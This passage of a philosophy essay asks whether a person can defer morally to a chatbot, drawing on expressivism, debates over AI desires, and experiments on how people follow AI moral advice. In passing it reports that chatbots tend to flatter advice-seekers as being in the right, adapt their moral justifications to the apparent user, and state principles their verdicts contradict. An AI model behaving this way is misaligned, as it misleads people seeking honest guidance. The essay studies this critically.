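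A realist can reply that this hardly matters, because the chatbot's answers might match the moral facts as a compass needle matches north, even if the chatbot believes nothing. A quasi-realist can similarly reply that Ines can endorse consulting the chatbot even if it makes no judgments. So the argument shows at most that Ines is not deferring in the strict sense, and she may still have good reason to follow the chatbot's answer.

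If people are as uneasy about Ines as they would be if she had asked a friend, their unease can't depend on her adopting another person's judgment. That would fit Enoch's view that the unease is about opaque moral evidence in general.

### Whether AI systems have conative attitudes

The second premise can also be disputed. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems have desires on most leading theories of desire. They discuss language agents, which combine a large language model (the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text) with software that stores observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, researchers placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into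 its plans.

According to a widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have this disposition. Another theory ascribes desires to anything whose behavior makes sense as the rational pursuit of them, and it is hard to make sense of the party planner's conversations without mentioning the party. The main exception is the hedonic theory, which holds that desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If AI systems cannot be conscious, they have no desires in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could conceivably have a desire that moved him to act from duty but gave him no pleasure.

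Even if they are right, it does not follow that Ines's chatbot disapproves of fraud. Their argument is about agents with stored goals, and a chatbot that answers a single question may have no goal that bears on expenses claims. If it has a goal of being helpful, that is an attitude toward helping Ines, not disapproval of what Daniel did.

Evidence about the models themselves is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, across a range of recent models, expressed preferences do not reliably work as incentives. People usually doubt that someone wants a thing if she never tries to get it, so this finding counts against ascribing desires to these models. The researchers did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they allow that preference-seeking behavior might appear in other settings.

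*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines claims that researchers have found states in language models that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It concludes that the states meet some very minimal conditions for functioning this way, but that they might instead be more like desires or preferences. If they are, an expressivist who thinks moral judgments are sentiments would consider them the wrong kind of state to be moral judgments, though one who thinks moral judgments can be desires might welcome the result.

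*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that could identify moral categories from a model's internal activity. But a system can represent what people consider wrong without being against it, as an anthropologist can know a society's taboos without sharing them. The paper also cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's verdicts on particular cases do not fit the principles it states. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that some paired high-minded justifications with choices that reflected much less developed moral reasoning. If a person did this constantly, people would suspect that she did not mean what she said. But people are often hypocrites and still make moral judgments.

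Whether an expressivist should think that an AI can make moral judgments therefore depends largely on which attitude those judgments express. If they are sentiments such as guilt and indignation, we currently have little reason to think that a chatbot makes any. If they are plans, as Gibbard came to think, the case for AI moral judgment is stronger, since language agents already form and revise plans. Lu says that an AI could have a moral intention, meaning a commitment to act in a certain way for a moral reason, without any feelings or desires. If so, Lu's objection to noncognitivism does not obviously apply to Gibbard's view.

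An AI agent can follow a plan not to help with fraud merely because its developers told it to. An expressivist would presumably want a more stable and general commitment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and do not speak from one stable standpoint. A person who condemned fraud in one conversation and defended it in the next would not seem to have a settled plan either.

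In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good without being able to feel. They think current systems lack both capacities and later ones will not acquire them spontaneously, but developers may soon be able to build systems that have them. Whether Ines has someone to defer to could then depend on which chatbot she uses. Alternatively, an expressivist could lower the requirements for making a moral judgment. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which play some of the role of beliefs and desires in explaining a system's behavior, without settling whether the system has a mind. The expressivist would still have to decide whether generalized disapproval is enough for a moral judgment.

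### A report of other people's attitudes

Whether or not the chatbot has attitudes of its own, Ines might treat its answer as information about other people's. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to give answers that human raters prefer. Lu describes the ethics of current systems as a reflection of the values of the people who build them. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, calls models statistical mirrors that express a compressed average of human norms. (The word "expressivism" is a little misleading here, since a mirror does not have the attitudes it reflects.)

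This reading fits some early systems very well. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, a program that learned from a single medical ethicist and could not have learned from two who disagreed. For each training case, she rated how strongly four duties, including respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, bore on each possible response, and then said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that accounted for all her verdicts and applied it to new cases, so its output was in effect a prediction of what she would advise.

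If Ines reads her chatbot's answer in a similar way, she takes it to mean that people like those whose writing and ratings trained the system would say she ought to report Daniel. This is a claim about what people think, so it can be true or false even if emotivism is correct. The system has drawn on far more evidence about their views than she has. She might use the answer to check whether friendship has made her too lenient, or conclude from it that donors expect volunteers to report fraud and that she owes it to them to do so. This is not pure deference, because she relies on the chatbot for a non-moral fact and supplies the moral reasoning herself, as the hearer in the Nazi Case does when he relies on his friend's historical knowledge.

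Ines could also adopt the verdict simply because those people hold it. That would be pure deference to them, not to the chatbot, which would only be passing on their opinion, as a newspaper does when it prints a poll. But in some cases, nobody may hold the verdict. Suppose a much simpler system has learned from three raters and recommends reporting a friend if and only if the fraud is serious, loyalty does not excuse silence, and the likely punishment is not too harsh. Each rater thinks a different condition fails in Daniel's case, so each thinks Ines need not report him. But for each condition, two of the three raters think it is met. If the system follows the majority on each condition, it will recommend reporting him, although none of the raters would.

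### A prediction of her own conclusion

Ines might instead treat the AI's answer as a prediction of what she would conclude if she thought about Daniel for a week. Following it would then resemble the drunk man's deference to his sober self. She would not be adopting a judgment because someone else holds it, so she would not meet one of the conditions of pure deference. The prediction is also a non-moral claim about her, which she could test by spending a week thinking. Quasi-realists should welcome this reading, since Blackburn explains moral doubt by appeal to what a person would think after improving her outlook.

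However, a few typed lines give a chatbot little basis for predicting what Ines in particular would conclude. If two people with opposite views about loyalty described the same fraud and got the same answer, it could be a good prediction for both only if reflection would bring them to agree. Chatbots may also tend to predict what users want to hear rather than what they would conclude on reflection. Lu cites evidence that chatbots often tell people seeking advice that they are in the right when the chatbots should be identifying a wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to who the user seems to be.

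Another way to avoid treating the chatbot as a moral judge is to accept its advice as a kind of useful fiction. According to Lu, Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank think this is the least demanding way for a person to accept an AI's moral advice. On this view, moral claims are the sort of thing that could be true, but no moral facts make them true, and making such a claim does not require any motivation. Ines could then act on the chatbot's answer without thinking it true, but it is doubtful that she would have adopted the verdict at all.

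None of these readings answers Hills's objection. If the chatbot correctly predicts that Ines would decide to report Daniel, she skips the week of thinking that would have shown her why she should report him. So if people remain uneasy about her when she treats the answer as a prediction or a report, their unease is not only about pure deference.

### How people rate and follow AI moral advice

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an early experiment on the subject in 2023. bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement* reports that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice when the researchers reworded the same dilemma, but that the advice still influenced their 767 participants. SciTechDaily reports that participants may have underestimated this influence. When they said what they would have judged without the advice, their answers still leaned toward it.

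The same researchers then tested whether the advice influenced people because of its arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, published in 2026 as *Justification optional*, 1,269 participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before judging, each participant read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who judged it right to push.

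| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78 | 19 |

Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. The study had no group without advice, so it does not show how much each kind of advice changed people's judgments. Wolff's dissertation also found that AI and human advice had comparable effects, but it suggests that the direction of the advice matters. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice against the sacrifice reliably changed people's choices, while advice in favor of it had little effect.

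In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read selfish or altruistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that a philosopher had written it. Whether the advice was selfish or altruistic shifted answers by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1).

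In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out an AI adviser, which the researchers had set up to give some of them absurd advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the adviser recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, and participants who had seen absurd advice were about as likely to be swayed as those who had seen good advice.

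The third study is the most relevant to Ines. Landes and colleagues recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with good reasons, ridiculous reasons or no reasons. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), people given no reasons moved about 7 points toward the recommendation. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, and ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The researchers conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough.

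This may overstate how much people deferred. To keep the lengths equal, the advice without reasons restated the dilemma, including the higher price, so participants could have supplied the obvious reason themselves. The averages also imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, so reasons may have had a small effect that the study was too small to detect. The changes were also modest. Across the two groups that read good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, which still favored keeping the promise, whereas Ines adopts the chatbot's verdict outright.

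According to Landes and colleagues, Danica Dillion and others found in 2025 that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Style could explain some of the difference. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that compared GPT-4's advice with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column and gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, to try to rule out this explanation.

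Also in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trust human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when the advice is identical. They also found that people are especially wary of utilitarian advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. In *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, Shryock (2025) connects the distrust with worries that AI lacks human experience and understanding. Dillion's and Myers's results are compatible, because people can think well of advice while distrusting its source.

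People followed AI advice about as readily as human advice, which is the most interesting result for expressivists. If people avoided moral deference because they sensed that a judgment must come from someone with an attitude, they should have followed the AI less. A chatbot's apparent lack of attitudes might even make it more persuasive. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that people often see a chatbot's messages as free of personal motives or agendas. But a participant who moves a slider may not have formed any sentiment, so these results don't rule out Fletcher's explanation. The experiments also measured what people do with advice, whereas the unease is a reaction to someone who defers. Researchers could measure that reaction by repeating Brick's study of Eleanor with a chatbot in place of the friend. If participants thought less of Eleanor for trusting the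 chatbot, even when they considered it as reliable as the friend, the adviser's lack of attitudes might be part of the reason.

### Being moved by an AI's reasons

Suppose the chatbot had added that the missing £9,000 would have paid for a winter's hot meals, and that the people who went without them could not have known why. If this makes Ines see why she should report Daniel, she is no longer relying on the verdict. The same words on a poster would have convinced her just as well. The chatbot need not have attitudes, because the reasons give her something of her own to be indignant about. She also gains some of the understanding that Hills thinks she needs. Landes and colleagues make a similar point about a friend who reminds you that you want a bike only for a flat ride to work. You can then see for yourself that an expensive mountain bike would be a mistake, even if you don't trust your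 friend's judgment of bikes.

Ines may still depend on the chatbot for facts. If she did not know about the meals, she has to trust it about them, and to that extent her deference is impure. She also depends on which reasons it gives her. Krügel and his colleagues got plausible arguments from ChatGPT both for and against pushing the stranger, and a chatbot could presumably also have written a moving paragraph about loyalty to Daniel.

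Ines may also find it hard to tell whether the reasons or the verdict moved her. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, participants who read good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, but they did not change their answers significantly more than people who read none. So Ines should not rely only on her impression that the reasons convinced her. She could ask herself what she would think if Daniel had taken £90, or if he had already paid the money back. If she can't answer without asking the chatbot again, she has probably just accepted its verdict.

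### What would change as systems improve

Doubts about reliability should weaken as AI systems get better. Developers can work on making answers independent of how a question is worded, although consistent answers may still be wrong. A good adviser may also become easier to identify. Ines could test a chatbot on hundreds of old cases, each reworded twenty times, whereas few friends would agree to that much testing.

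As with any moral adviser, though, she can only check the answers against moral judgments she already accepts. Suppose she tries 200 cases, and the chatbot agrees with her considered judgment in all 180 easy ones but only 10 of the 20 hard ones. It agrees with her 95 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on the sort of question she would need to ask. Even people who have such a record may not use it well. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted the adviser less after it had said absurd things, but its next piece of advice was no less persuasive.

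The objection that there is nobody to defer to might also weaken if developers build systems that have conative attitudes. But those attitudes would belong to the system. Fletcher's explanation implies that if Ines feels no disapproval of what Daniel did, she would find it about as hard to adopt a chatbot's sincere disapproval as a friend's.

Greater reliability also does not answer the objection from understanding, since a "yes" from a perfect system explains no more than a "yes" from a poor one. A better system could give better explanations, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes scholars who want artificial advisers to prompt reflection rather than give verdicts. If Ines understands such an explanation, the objection no longer applies. But the system cannot understand it for her, and she may not read all of it.

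Fileva's concern about collective moral governance could become more serious as systems improve, because more people would have good reason to consult them. A thousand people who copied one very reliable system's answers might be right more often than they would be on their own. But when the system was wrong, they would all be wrong, and few would be in the habit of checking its answers.
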